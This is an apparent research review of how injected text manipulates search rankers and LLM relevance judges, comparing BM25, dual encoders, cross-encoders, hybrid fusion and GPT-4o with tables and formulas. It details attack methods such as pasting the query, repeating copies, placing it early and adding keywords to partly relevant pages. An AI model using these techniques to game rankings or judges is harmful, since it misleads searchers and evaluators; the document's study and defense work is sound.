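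The threshold can't be the main cause, though, because Parry and colleagues used no threshold in either row, and changing only the source of the text moved BM25's result from −0.20 to −0.97. The threshold, the choice of documents, or both could explain the remaining difference from −0.03.

In ABNIRML, T5 appeared to score documents higher when irrelevant sentences were added. This matches, to the second decimal, what Parry and colleagues found for text close to the query's subject. With text from other queries, monoT5 on balance scored the clean original higher. So an irrelevant sentence tends to raise a neural model's score if it is close to the topic, but not if it is a random advert.

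BM25 penalizes truly unrelated text almost every time, much more reliably than monoT5 does. The common claim that neural models are fooled more than BM25 is therefore right for off-topic injection, provided that "fooled" means giving too small a penalty.

BM25's advantage also depends on the advertiser not knowing the query, because including a few query words in the advert can cancel the drop in score. In the earlier example of a seven-word query and a 60-word passage, a 20-word advert that repeats three of the query words would raise the passage's BM25 score by about 4% instead of lowering it by 12%.

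### Ranking competitions between people

All these tests used text generated by rule or with software. *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations* (Goren, Kurland and colleagues, 2018) instead used documents that people wrote to win a ranking competition. The 52 competitors, all students, wrote texts of up to 150 words for 31 queries with commercial appeal and revised them over eight rounds. After each round, they saw the ranking and their rivals' texts, and high ranks earned them bonus points in their course.

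The ranker was LambdaMART, which uses decision trees to combine hand-designed measurements of a document and query. Five annotators labeled each document as valid, keyword-stuffed or spam, and the organizers penalized documents that at least four annotators labeled as keyword-stuffed or spam.

Goren and colleagues call a ranking robust if small changes to the documents don't change it much. One of their measures, top change, is the share of cases in which a different document takes first place after a round of edits. Another is Kendall's tau distance, the share of document pairs whose order reverses:

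$$\text{KT}=\frac{\text{number of reversed pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here *n* is the number of documents. Five documents form ten pairs, so swapping only two adjacent documents gives a distance of 0.1. Lower values mean a more stable ranking.

*Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applied both measures to 11 rankers, using the students' documents. BM25 had the lowest top change, followed by query likelihood, another word-counting formula. ColBERT was fifth, BERT tied for seventh and LambdaMART came last.

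That makes BM25 the most stable ranker in the test, but not necessarily resistant to keyword stuffing. A system that sorted documents by their authors' surnames would have a top change of zero, and so would one that ranked the same stuffed page first in every round. A ranker that correctly demoted a page as soon as its author stuffed it would look less stable.

Stability is even harder to interpret because annotators judged 1,113 of the 1,279 documents relevant, so most of the movement was among acceptable answers. Wu and colleagues suggest that BM25's rankings barely moved because the formula is the least sensitive to differences between relevant documents, which can be a weakness as easily as a strength. The students were also writing for LambdaMART, so nobody was trying to beat BM25. A fairer test of stuffing would use the annotators' labels to check whether stuffed documents rank higher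 than valid ones under BM25 and under BERT. Wu and colleagues measured only ranking quality and how much the rankings moved.

In later competitions, reported in *Competitive Retrieval* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024), 84 students competed on 30 topics. The ranker was BERT, a neural model, in two competitions and LambdaMART in two others. One competition with each ranker allowed AI writing tools. Most annotators judged 9% of documents keyword-stuffed when students worked without AI tools and 6% when they had them. The quality labels didn't differ between the two rankers, so there is no sign that BERT drew more stuffing than LambdaMART. However, the students didn't know which ranker they faced, and the organizers had warned them about stuffing.

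The rankers differed more in how much a query's wording affected which documents won. Each topic had three queries expressing the same need. About two-thirds of the documents that won any query won all three with LambdaMART, compared with only 7% to 9% with BERT. This suggests that attackers who can't guess the exact query would have a harder time against BERT. These competitions don't compare BERT directly with BM25, because LambdaMART used nine measurements, including the scores from both BM25 and BERT.

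### Combining BM25 with a dual encoder

If BM25 is weak against one kind of injection and dual encoders are too lenient with the other, an obvious idea is to run both and merge the results. A common way to do this is reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the scores and uses only each document's rank in each list:

$$\text{RRF}(d)=\sum_{m}\frac{1}{60+\text{rank}_m(d)}$$

The sum runs over the retrievers *m* that list the document. Sung and colleagues used this formula for their hybrid, with the same constant of 60.

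Merging helps when query injection fools only one of the retrievers. Suppose the pasted query puts the van advert first in BM25's list, but the dual encoder leaves it out of its top 100. The advert's merged score is then 1/61, and any passage ranked 61st or better in both lists beats it. If the dual encoder ranks the advert 50th, a passage must rank about 18th or better in both lists to be sure of beating it. Such a disagreement between the retrievers is plausible when a web passage of normal length contains one copy of the query, since most of the dual encoders that Tamber and Lin tested seldom ranked such passages near the top.

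Merging results from two retrievers stops helping when the injection fools both, as with short carrier texts or several copies of the query. In the 2026 stress test, BM25 and BGE-small each had a planted document in the top ten for every SciFact query, so merging their lists could hardly have kept the planted text out. Sung and colleagues did not test that pairing, but their hybrid of BM25 and LSA did worse than either part on NFCorpus, with 91.0% exposure compared with 87.6% and 82.4%. Even with one planted document per query instead of five, the hybrid's exposure was 100% on SciFact and 88.9% on NFCorpus.

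The attacker also didn't need to know the whole query to fool the hybrid. For SciFact queries with at least eight content words, planted documents containing two of those words, chosen at random, reached the top ten for 39.5% of queries. With four words, the rate was 89.5%. These figures may not hold for a hybrid with a modern dual encoder. LSA was by far the weakest retriever in the study, and adding it to BM25 made the results worse even without planted documents.

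In a merged ranking, BM25 substantially penalizes off-topic injection. Suppose a passage ranks first in both lists, and an advert at the end lowers it by the average drops that Parry and colleagues measured, 18 places under BM25 and about 5 under Contriever. Its merged score is then 1/(60 + 19) + 1/(60 + 6), or 0.0278, the same as that of a passage ranked about 12th in both lists. The dual encoder alone would have ranked it about sixth. These numbers are only illustrative, because the averages come from reordering BM25's top 100. The merged system also has BM25's weakness that it can't tell an advert from a useful detail.

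A reranker can undo even this gain. If the merged list only decides which 50 or 100 candidates are reranked, a passage that ranks high in one of the source lists will usually be included. The cross-encoder then sets the final order, and an advert at the end of a good passage does little to lower its rank.

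## Why do neural models reward injected text, and why does its position matter?

Pasting the query into a text raises its neural score partly because neural models also match words. Experiments on the internals of one dual encoder and one cross-encoder have found components that respond to repeated words or to words shared with the query. Position matters partly because models learn to favor the part of a text where answers usually appeared in training, as retraining experiments show. In MS MARCO, answers usually come early in the passage. These findings don't fully explain why an injected query works best at the start for some models and in the middle or at the end for others.

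| Possible cause | What it would explain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Components that match or count words | Why query and keyword injection work at all | Interventions inside two models |
| A single vector for the whole passage | Why dual encoders are fooled most by repeated queries and short carrier texts | Fits the pattern |
| No irrelevant training passages that contain the query | Why models don't discount a pasted query | Fits comparisons between existing models |
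| Early answers in the training data | Why early text counts more | Retraining experiments |
| The resulting preference for early text | Why a pasted query works best at the start | Fits most of the affected models, with two exceptions |

### Four preferences of dual encoders

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) measures four preferences that injected text can exploit. It uses Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia texts in which annotators have marked facts as a subject, a relation and an object. In one such fact, the subject is the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the relation is "publisher" and the object is Ubisoft. A template turns the subject and relation into a question ("Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?"), and the object is the answer. The annotations show which sentences name the subject and which contain the answer, so the researchers could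 build pairs of documents that differ in one respect.

| Test | One document | The other document |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | The answer sentence alone | The same sentence followed by other sentences from the article |
| Position | The answer sentence first | The answer sentence last |
| Literal match | The same short name as in the query ("Seyhun") | A longer form of the name ("Houshang Seyhoun") |
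| Repetition | The answer sentence and two more that name the subject | The answer sentence and two that don't |
| Answer presence | A sentence with the subject and the answer | A sentence with the subject only |

Both documents contain the answer in every test except the last, so a good retriever should score them about equally. Fayyaz and colleagues ran each test on 250 questions and six dual encoders, and summarized the score differences with a paired t-statistic:

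$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *d̄* is the average difference between the two scores, *s<sub>d</sub>* the standard deviation of the differences and *n* the number of pairs. Values above 1.97 are statistically significant. In the literal-match test, *t* was about 17 for Dragon+, one of the two most accurate models in the study, and about 14 for the MS MARCO version of Contriever. With 250 pairs, the average difference was therefore roughly one standard deviation of the differences. The statistic measures how consistent a preference is, but not how many places it would move a document in a ranking.

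The dual encoders favored the left-hand document in all four preference tests. Brevity, literal match and position had the strongest effects, and repetition had a weaker one. Most models also favored the document that contained the answer, though less strongly than one would hope. The original Contriever, which had no supervised training, tended to favor the document without the answer.

Query injection can exploit all four preferences. The pasted text matches the query literally, extra copies add repetition, an attacker can put it first, and a short carrier text keeps the whole passage brief. The preference for brevity makes off-topic injection harder, because the injected message lengthens a relevant passage.

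Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the preferences in one test. A "foil" document gave the subject's name twice, followed by a sentence that named the subject without answering the question. The other document had the answer sentence in the middle of eight sentences from an unrelated document. The six dual encoders chose the document with the answer in only 0.4% to 2.4% of cases, compared with 7.6% for ColBERTv2 and 8.0% for ReasonIR-8B, a much larger retriever.

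These figures come from a test that handicaps the right document as much as it helps the wrong one. In the printed example, the sentence about Ubisoft is surrounded by text about a town in Nigeria, while the foil is about the right game. That is more off-topic text than any advertiser would inject. The test shows that these models rank a short text on the right subject above an answer surrounded by unrelated material. It doesn't show how often such a foil would outrank an ordinary page that answers the question, or how an advert for vans would rank in the foil's place.

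The researchers also added a false answer to the foil. Five of the six dual encoders scored this foil higher than the true document every time, and the sixth did so in 98.8% of cases. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when given the true document, but did worse with the foil than with no document.

The researchers also examined 60 retrieval failures by hand and noted the likely causes, sometimes more than one per failure. They cited a long document in 33 cases, literal matching in 11, repetition in six and position in two. Position bias is easy to demonstrate with constructed pairs, but it may cause few of the errors that users see.

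### Does rewriting the query reduce these preferences?

Many search systems that supply text to language models have another model rewrite the user's query first. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this reduces the four preferences, using six retrievers and 200 document pairs per preference. Simple rewriting rephrases the query. HyDE has a language model write a passage that might answer the query, then searches with that passage instead. Query2Doc appends such a passage to the original query. The "adapted" versions use a language model given extra training on the article behind the test documents.

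The table gives the average strength of the preferences (the mean absolute value of *t*) and the results of the combined test for CoCoDR, the retriever that improved most.

| Query used | Average strength of preferences | Chose the document with the answer (CoCoDR) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.72 | 2.0% |
| Simple rewriting | 4.02 | 3.6% |
| HyDE | 6.95 | 20.0% |
| HyDE, adapted | 6.78 | 26.0% |
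| Query2Doc | 6.15 | 18.0% |
| Query2Doc, adapted | 6.07 | 19.2% |

Simple rewriting cut the average by 54% but hardly helped in the combined test. Goyal and colleagues explain that rewriting made the scores noisier. Since *t* divides the average difference by its standard error, more noise lowers *t* even if the retriever still favors the same documents. Their other measurements support this, because under all five methods a document's score became more closely correlated with how often the document repeated the query's words.

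The 26% result is too optimistic for real use, because the language model had been trained on the article that contained the answer, and a search system can't identify that article in advance. Without training on that article, HyDE still reached 20% on CoCoDR. But Goyal and colleagues also report this test for two other retrievers, RetroMAE and Contriever, and neither exceeded 5.2% with any method.

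Goyal and colleagues distinguish preferences that arise when a model compares the query and document, such as literal matching, from those already built into the document's vector, such as position. Rewriting the query can change only the first kind. It might therefore make a query pasted into a document less effective, because the pasted text would no longer match the search exactly, but they did not test injected queries.

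### Components that count words

The preference tests show what retrievers favor, but not how the network produces that preference. In *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) used a method called activation patching to study the internals of TAS-B, a small dual encoder. They made two versions of a passage, one ending with an extra query word, such as "snowfall", and the other with a filler word, such as "a". They ran the model on both, then ran it again on the filler version while replacing one component's output with its output from the "snowfall" run. If the score rises toward that of the "snowfall" version, the component carries part of the effect.

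Chen and colleagues identified a group of attention heads (small units that pass information between words) in TAS-B that detect duplicate words in the early layers and pass the signal on to later ones. TAS-B encodes a passage without the query, so the encoding can reflect that "snowfall" is repeated but not that it is a search term. This may help explain why a second copy of the query did so much more than the first in most of the dual encoders that Tamber and Lin tested, since many of the query's words become duplicates only with the second copy. That link is an inference. Chen and colleagues also chose the 100 queries, out of about 6,800, whose scores reacted most to the added word, so their experiment shows that the mechanism exists but not how strong it is for a typical query.

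*Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (2025) extended the method and found attention heads that encode diminishing returns from repetition, a property BM25 has by design.

The evidence for cross-encoders is more detailed and concerns a model that Tamber and Lin attacked. *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025) traces how the MiniLM cross-encoder computes its score. Thirteen attention heads match each query word with identical or similar words in the passage. Their signals also reflect passage length and diminishing returns from repeated matches. The model's table of word vectors stores a measure of each word's rarity. Four later heads appear to combine these signals much as BM25 does, except that related words can also earn some credit, such as "Toronto" for "Quebec".

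Lu and colleagues tested this by altering the model. When they disabled the 13 matching heads, the average score of passages with an extra query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4, though disabling the heads may also damage other functions. Changing the stored rarity of a word also changed the scores of texts that repeated it, mostly in the expected direction. A simple formula built from these parts had a median correlation of 0.84 with the model's actual scores across groups of queries from 12 collections, compared with 0.46 for BM25. The formula therefore approximates the model's scores well but doesn't fully explain them.

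A pasted query gives these heads an exact match for every query word. The diminishing returns also fit MiniLM's results, where the third copy of the query added much less than the second. Matching similar words may also explain why about half of the random passages still missed MiniLM's top five even with three copies. Related words such as "nap" and "hours" raise the score of a genuine answer about cats throughout its text, but an advert for vans lacks such words.

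### One vector for a whole passage

A dual encoder computes a vector for each token and then reduces these to a single vector, a step called pooling. Both versions of Contriever average the token vectors. The other four dual encoders in the study by Fayyaz and colleagues use first-token pooling, which takes the vector of a special marker at the start of the input. That marker gathers information from the other tokens through attention.

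Averaging makes the effect of added text easy to see. Suppose an attacker adds a text *x* of *m* tokens to a passage *p* of *n* tokens, and the token vectors stay as they were. With a dot product as the score,

$$\text{sim}(q,\,x\oplus p)=\frac{m}{m+n}\,\text{sim}(q,x)+\frac{n}{m+n}\,\text{sim}(q,p)$$

The combined text's score is the average of the scores its two parts would get alone, weighted by length. If every word is one token, adding a seven-word query to a 58-word passage gives the query 11% of the weight, and adding three copies gives it 27%. Adding one copy to a 12-word text gives it 37%. As the query's share grows, the combined vector moves closer to the vector of the query alone. The formula also applies to off-topic injection. Adding a 17-word advert to a relevant 58-word passage leaves 77% of the weight with the relevant text.

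The real effect is more complicated, because each token's vector depends on the words around it and many models compare only the directions of the query and document vectors. With first-token pooling, the weights come from attention, so a model could in principle learn to ignore the advert, but it must set those weights before it receives the query.

Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that irrelevant text "pollutes" the vector under both kinds of pooling, and that this causes the preference for short documents. They did not test this by changing the pooling method within a model. Compressing a passage into one vector also can't be the main reason that query injection works. Cross-encoders process the query and passage together, yet a single copy of the query succeeded more often against most of them than against most dual encoders, though the cross-encoders had far fewer competing passages to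 rank. Pooling better explains why attacks on dual encoders usually need several copies of the query or a short carrier text.

### What training leaves out

Most dual encoders learn by comparing a correct passage with incorrect ones, called negatives. Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2024), in *Dwell in the Beginning*, used a typical training objective. For one query *q* with a correct passage *p*<sup>+</sup> and negatives *p<sub>j</sub>*<sup>−</sup>, it is

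$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(q,\,p^{+})}}{e^{\cos(q,\,p^{+})}+\sum_j e^{\cos(q,\,p_j^{-})}}$$

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Training makes this number smaller by moving the correct passage closer to the query and the negatives further away. Any feature that separates the two groups helps, whether or not it has anything to do with answering the question.

When Coelho and colleagues trained on MS MARCO, they compared each query with 5,120 documents. Nine were hard negatives, chosen for that query because they were hard to tell from the correct document. Nearly all the others belonged to different queries, and a model can reject most of those because they share few words with the query. The hard negatives teach a model that a passage can contain the query's words without answering it, as do the BM25 negatives that Karpukhin and colleagues used. But both kinds are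 real documents, which seldom contain the user's whole question followed by unrelated text. Ordinary training therefore does little to teach a model to score "How long do cats sleep. Our garage sells used vans" low.

Unsupervised training can reward copied text even more directly. In one common method, the model learns to match two random spans from the same document. If each span covers 30% of the document, the two overlap about two-thirds of the time, so many pairs share identical text. This may partly explain why Contriever, which was trained on such pairs, ranked nearly all of Ben-Tov and Sharif's query-carrying texts in its top ten.

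The two E5 models differ mainly in supervised training. E5-unsup was easier to fool with one copy of the query in a random passage, but E5-sup was easier to fool with three. Supervised training may have taught E5-sup to discount a single question in a passage of normal length, but not three identical questions in a row, which natural negatives hardly ever contain.

The comparison is only suggestive because supervised training added labels, new data and new negatives, and Tamber and Lin did not vary them separately. Some researchers have retrained models on injected examples as a defense, which tests more directly whether such examples were missing from the original training.

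### Why early text counts more

*Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking* (Hofstätter, Lipani and colleagues, 2021) found that answers in MS MARCO's relevant passages were heavily concentrated near the start, while those in SQuAD were spread almost evenly. The MS MARCO annotators worked through about ten passages per question, which may have favored passages that gave the answer early. In an earlier study, annotators who saw one passage at a time selected answers from all parts of it about equally.

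To test whether models learn this pattern, the researchers cut each passage at a random point and swapped the two parts, which spread the answers evenly. The table gives NDCG@10 on the original and the rearranged test passages.

| Model | Training passages | Original test | Rearranged test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT cross-encoder | Original | 0.432 | 0.395 |
| BERT cross-encoder | Rearranged | 0.416 | 0.415 |
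| BERT dual encoder | Original | 0.373 | 0.329 |
| BERT dual encoder | Rearranged | 0.362 | 0.364 |

Models trained on the original passages did worse when answers could appear anywhere in a passage, and training on rearranged passages removed this drop. The awkward cut left by rearranging a passage explains little of the drop, because the same rearrangement lowered the cross-encoder's score on SQuAD only from 0.908 to 0.902.

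Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, ran the most thorough test of position bias in dual encoders. They had GPT-4o-mini write questions about the beginning, middle or end of Wikipedia articles, and kept only the questions that three rerankers all matched to the intended part. They then trained eight models on four sets of about 41,000 questions each. Three of the sets each covered a different part of the articles, and the fourth covered all three parts equally.

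All eight models came to favor the part of the passage that their training questions had targeted. When the answer was at the beginning of a long passage, ModernBERT-large scored 0.778 after training on beginnings and 0.475 after training on ends. When the answer was at the end, the scores were 0.447 and 0.743. Balanced training reduced sensitivity to position by 56% to 87% compared with the worst one-sided training.

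A bias toward early text can improve a model's published test results, so developers may overlook it. Yu and colleagues found that on FEVER, a standard test collection in which most of the evidence comes early, models trained on beginnings averaged 0.491, compared with 0.357 for those with balanced training.

The bias starts before fine-tuning. Coelho and colleagues checked a model after each stage of training and found no preference for early text after ordinary language training. The preference appeared once the model learned to match spans from the same document, even though the spans came evenly from all parts of it. They suspect this is because web writers tend to put the most important information first. Fine-tuning on MS MARCO then made the preference stronger.

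Researchers have also studied pooling as a possible cause of the position effect. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) found that in the embedding model mGTE, the pooling token gives the most attention weight to the first 128 or so tokens of a long text. An average MS MARCO passage has 58 words and fits within those tokens, so the finding can't show whether the start of such a passage counts more than its end. *LMK > CLS* (2026) argues that first-token pooling inherently favors early text and that training on short texts amplifies this. Its evidence comes from documents of more than 8,192 tokens.

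Yu and colleagues trained ModernBERT-base with four pooling methods. In each case, the model favored the part of the text that its training questions had targeted. Pooling may affect the strength of this bias in long documents, but it doesn't determine which part of the text the model favors.

Not every current model favors early text. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025), an earlier version of *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval*, compared questions whose answers start in the first 100 characters of a passage with those whose answers start after the first 500. NDCG@10 (out of 100) fell from 85.2 on early answers to 71.1 on late ones for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, but only from 93.0 to 90.7 for NV-Embed-v2. The three rerankers in the study scored slightly higher on late answers. *PosIR* (2026) found that NV-Embed-v2 favors late text in long documents.

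The reranker result seems to conflict with the losses that Hofstätter and colleagues measured in a BERT cross-encoder. The rerankers are newer, and differences in training data may explain the change. They were also tested on finding real answers, and a model that finds an answer anywhere in a passage may still score the passage differently depending on where a question is pasted into it.

### Where an injected query works best

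Tamber and Lin inserted one copy of the query or its keywords at the start, in the middle or at the end of a random passage. The table gives R@5 in percent.

| Model | Query, start | Query, middle | Query, end | Keywords, start | Keywords, middle | Keywords, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| BGE-large | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| E5-sup | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
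| E5-unsup | 18.4 | 3.3 | 37.3 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 10.5 |
| Arctic-base | 4.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| MiniLM | 36.9 | 21.2 | 15.1 | 28.0 | 4.9 | 7.8 |
| MonoT5-base | 26.6 | 15.3 | 3.7 | 22.9 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| MonoT5-large | 25.6 | 14.6 | 1.9 | 16.3 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| RankT5-base | 8.5 | 17.9 | 12.6 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 8.9 |

Placing the query at the start worked best against MiniLM and both monoT5 models. For MonoT5-base, moving the query from the start to the end lowered R@5 from 26.6% to 3.7%. Arctic-base shows the same pattern at much lower rates. For BGE-base, BGE-large and E5-sup, the rates are so close to zero that the differences between positions are only a handful of passages.

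Keywords lost much more of their effect in the middle than the full query did. In MiniLM, for example, keywords fell from 28.0% to 4.9% and the query from 36.9% to 21.2%. Tamber and Lin inserted the text between two random neighboring words, often mid-sentence. A few keywords may read as part of the surrounding sentence, while a complete question may still stand out.

A learned preference for early text would explain the results for MiniLM and monoT5. So would attention bleed-through, the idea that relevant text influences how a model processes the text after it. Neither explains why RankT5-base was most susceptible to a query injected in the middle. That result is especially puzzling because RankT5-base penalized an off-topic sentence most at the start, as a preference for early text would predict.

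E5-unsup's behavior is even harder to explain. Injecting the query at the end of random passages put them in the model's top five in 37.3% of cases, twice the rate for injection at the start. In scrambled passages, the start worked better, with a rate of 43.1% compared with 9.7% at the end. A fixed preference for the end of a text can't produce both results, so the effect must also depend on the surrounding words.

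Differences in training are the most likely cause of both exceptions, because RankT5-base and MonoT5-base start from the same T5 model, and supervised training reduced the E5 model's figure from 37.3% to 0.2%.

Yu and colleagues changed where answers appeared in the training data, but they did not paste queries into irrelevant passages. Doing so with their models could test whether a pasted query works best at the start because answers in the training data come early. If so, the models trained on the ends of articles should score an irrelevant passage highest when the query is pasted at the end.

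## Do language models that judge relevance see through injection?

Pasting the query into an unrelated passage almost never leads a strong LLM judge to call the passage relevant, though it does mislead some older and smaller judges. Even with a strong judge, pasting the query into a partly relevant passage often raises its grade, and a relevant passage often gets the top grade after someone has added an unrelated sentence.

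These mistakes matter because LLM grades now replace many human ones. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in a 2024 TREC track on retrieval-augmented generation, an LLM judge called UMBRELA graded passages for all 301 queries, while human assessors graded them without machine help for 27. Apple also used millions of LLM grades to train the App Store's search ranker, according to Christakopoulou, Patel and colleagues in *Scaling Search Relevance* (2026).

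A search engine could also use a judge as a final check on its results, to catch manipulated passages that its retriever and reranker missed. This would help only with manipulations the judge recognizes.

### The first gullibility tests

Alaofi and colleagues ran the first systematic test in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*. They used nine models from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and OpenAI, each with three prompts. The basic prompt gives the four grades and asks for a number. The rationale prompt also asks for an explanation, and the utility prompt asks how useful the passage would be to someone writing a report on the subject.

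The researchers first compared the models' grades with human grades for 4,222 passages from the 2021 and 2022 TREC tests. The models' most common error was to call a passage relevant when the human assessor had not. With the basic prompt, the passages that GPT-4 wrongly called relevant contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected. The researchers suspected that the query words themselves were misleading the models.

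To test this, they made a scrambled passage of 100 random words for each of the 53 queries from 2021. For each combination of model and prompt, they also picked 50 real passages that both the human assessors and the model had rejected. They then inserted the query at a random position, or scattered its words through the passage one by one. (The scattered words included ones like "how" and "do", so this differs slightly from keyword injection.)

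With the basic prompt, GPT-4 gave a grade of 3 to about 26% of the scrambled passages containing the query (roughly 14 of 53). Scattered query words fooled it less often, as did the full query under the other two prompts. GPT-4 gave real passages a grade above 0 more often, but that grade was usually a 1. GPT-4o, a later and cheaper model, was largely unaffected by the injected text, especially when the passage was scrambled.

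Alaofi and colleagues summarize each model's gullibility as a mean absolute error. They treat 0 as the correct grade for every manipulated passage, so the error is simply the average grade:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|g_i-0|=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i$$

Here *g<sub>i</sub>* is the grade of passage *i* and *n* is the number of passages. A judge that gives 26 of 100 passages a 3 and the rest a 0 has an error of 0.78. So does a judge that gives 78 of them a 1 and the rest a 0, although it never grades a passage as relevant.

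This matters for the real passages, on which all the models had larger errors. Search systems had retrieved those passages for the same query, so many were probably close to its subject. A grade of 1 requires only that a passage "seems related to the query", so it is hard to call that grade a serious mistake when the passage also contains the query.

### Agreement with human judges is a poor warning

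Researchers usually decide whether to trust an LLM judge by measuring its agreement with human assessors. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

*p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of passages on which the two agree, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Most of the more capable models in the study had values within the range that earlier research found between human assessors.

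Across the 27 combinations of model and prompt, agreement with humans (kappa) had a correlation of −0.678 with average error in the injection tests. Judges that agreed more with humans therefore tended to be less gullible, but agreement accounted for only about 46% of the variation in error. The basic prompt often produced high agreement but also high gullibility. One likely reason is that ordinary test collections contain few irrelevant passages with the whole query pasted in, so misjudging all of them barely lowers kappa.

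Another warning sign was that GPT-4, with the basic prompt, called 53% of the ordinary passages relevant, compared with 33% for human assessors and 32% for GPT-4o.

### What GPT-4o rejects and what it accepts

Tamber and Lin gave the same basic prompt to GPT-4o and to Llama-3.1, a small open model with 8 billion parameters. When they inserted the query into random passages, GPT-4o never gave a grade of 2 or 3, whether the passage had up to three copies at the start or one in the middle or at the end. With keywords, it graded at most 1.0% of passages 2 or higher. With three copies of the query, every retriever and reranker in the study was far easier to fool than GPT-4o.

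Llama-3.1 was nearly as resistant, except when keywords came at the end of a scrambled passage. It gave a grade of 2 in 22.3% of those cases, though never a 3.

Off-topic injection produced very different results. Tamber and Lin added random sentences to each judge's top-scoring passages. The table gives S@3 in percent, with S@2+ in brackets.

| Added text | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence, start | 53.2 (97.9) | 22.6 (59.5) |
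| One sentence, middle | 31.7 (94.6) | 25.1 (70.8) |
| One sentence, end | 30.6 (96.1) | 17.6 (59.8) |
| Two sentences, start | 55.7 (99.0) | 13.2 (61.6) |

The 97.9% isn't a failure rate, because grade 2 allows for an answer "hidden amongst extraneous information". With one sentence at the start, GPT-4o gave 44.7% of the passages a 2, the best fit, and 53.2% a 3, which is too high.

Tamber and Lin conclude that GPT-4o is often more vulnerable to off-topic injection than the much weaker Llama-3.1. GPT-4o does give more undeserved 3s, but Llama-3.1 gave a 0 or a 1 to about 40% of the passages with a sentence injected at the start. If those passages still answered the query, the low scores were also mistakes, and arguably worse ones for the searcher.

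GPT-4o was more lenient when the unrelated sentence came at the start of the passage, whereas retrievers and rerankers generally penalize text there most. Adding a second sentence at the start didn't lower GPT-4o's S@3 at all. Tamber and Lin don't explain why GPT-4o differs. Their prompt puts the passage between the query and the final instruction to grade it, so a sentence at the end of the passage comes right before that instruction. This may make it harder for the model to overlook, but nobody has tested this.

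The judges reacted to hateful content, unlike the retrievers and rerankers. GPT-4o gave a relevance score of 3 to 41.4% of passages that opened with a hateful sentence, compared with 63.1% of those that opened with a random sentence of similar length. For Llama-3.1, the difference was only about one percentage point.

GPT-4o was most lenient with passages it had written. After Tamber and Lin put a random sentence in front of them, it still gave a 3 to 93.0% of the 50-word passages and to all of the 200-word ones. Llama-3.1 gave a 3 to 0.4% of the 100-word passages and a 2, the grade that fits best, to about 95%. No other model wrote any passages, so the comparison can't show whether GPT-4o favors its own writing or the high grades reflect the passages' quality.

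### Why the studies seem to disagree

One study's headline result is that a pasted query fools LLM judges, while the other's is that it hardly ever does. Much of the difference comes from the models tested. The 26% figure is for a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and both studies found that GPT-4o resists queries in unrelated or nonsensical text.

The studies also started from different passages. Alaofi and colleagues used real passages that search systems had returned for the same query, while Tamber and Lin drew theirs at random from 8.4 million, so most were unrelated to the query. Raising a passage's grade from 0 to 1 also increases the mean absolute error but leaves S@3 and S@2+ unchanged. A judge that raises the grade this much when the query is pasted in therefore looks vulnerable in the study that uses mean absolute error and resistant in the one that uses S@3 and S@2+.

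Query injection works more often on passages that are already partly relevant. Tamber and Lin inserted the query once at the start of passages that GPT-4o had rated 2. GPT-4o then raised 46.0% of them to a 3 and lowered about 6%. Its near-perfect resistance to query injection therefore applies to pages like the van advert, but a site owner whose page partly answers the question can still gain a lot by pasting in the query.

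The type of query also matters. When random passages began with one copy of the query, Llama-3.1 gave a grade of 2 or higher to at most 2.2% of them in the TREC tests. That share rose to 15.9% on CLIMATE-FEVER and 25.3% on SciFact, where the queries are claims. monoT5-large was also easiest to fool on these two collections.

Tamber and Lin also compared which manipulated passages fooled the BGE-large retriever, the monoT5-large reranker and GPT-4o. Very few passages with injected queries or keywords fooled GPT-4o, so it could catch many of the unrelated passages that the other two promote. But many passages with injected off-topic text fooled GPT-4o as well as one or both of the other models, so a final check by GPT-4o would miss them.

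### A stricter prompt

Tamber and Lin tried to make GPT-4o stricter by adding instructions to its prompt to give a 0 to passages with harmful content that is irrelevant to the query, and not to give a 3 to passages with completely unrelated content. The table shows S@3 in percent, with S@2+ in brackets, averaged over positions and numbers of added sentences. The last row gives the mean absolute difference between GPT-4o's grades and the human ones.

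| | 2019 queries, basic prompt | 2019 queries, stricter prompt | 2020 queries, basic prompt | 2020 queries, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 42.5 (96.6) | 9.8 (89.5) | 42.2 (95.0) | 11.1 (90.5) |
| Hateful sentences | 24.0 (76.9) | 0.9 (16.9) | 23.7 (78.4) | 1.2 (17.3) |
| Difference from human grades | 0.563 | 0.637 | 0.461 | 0.564 |

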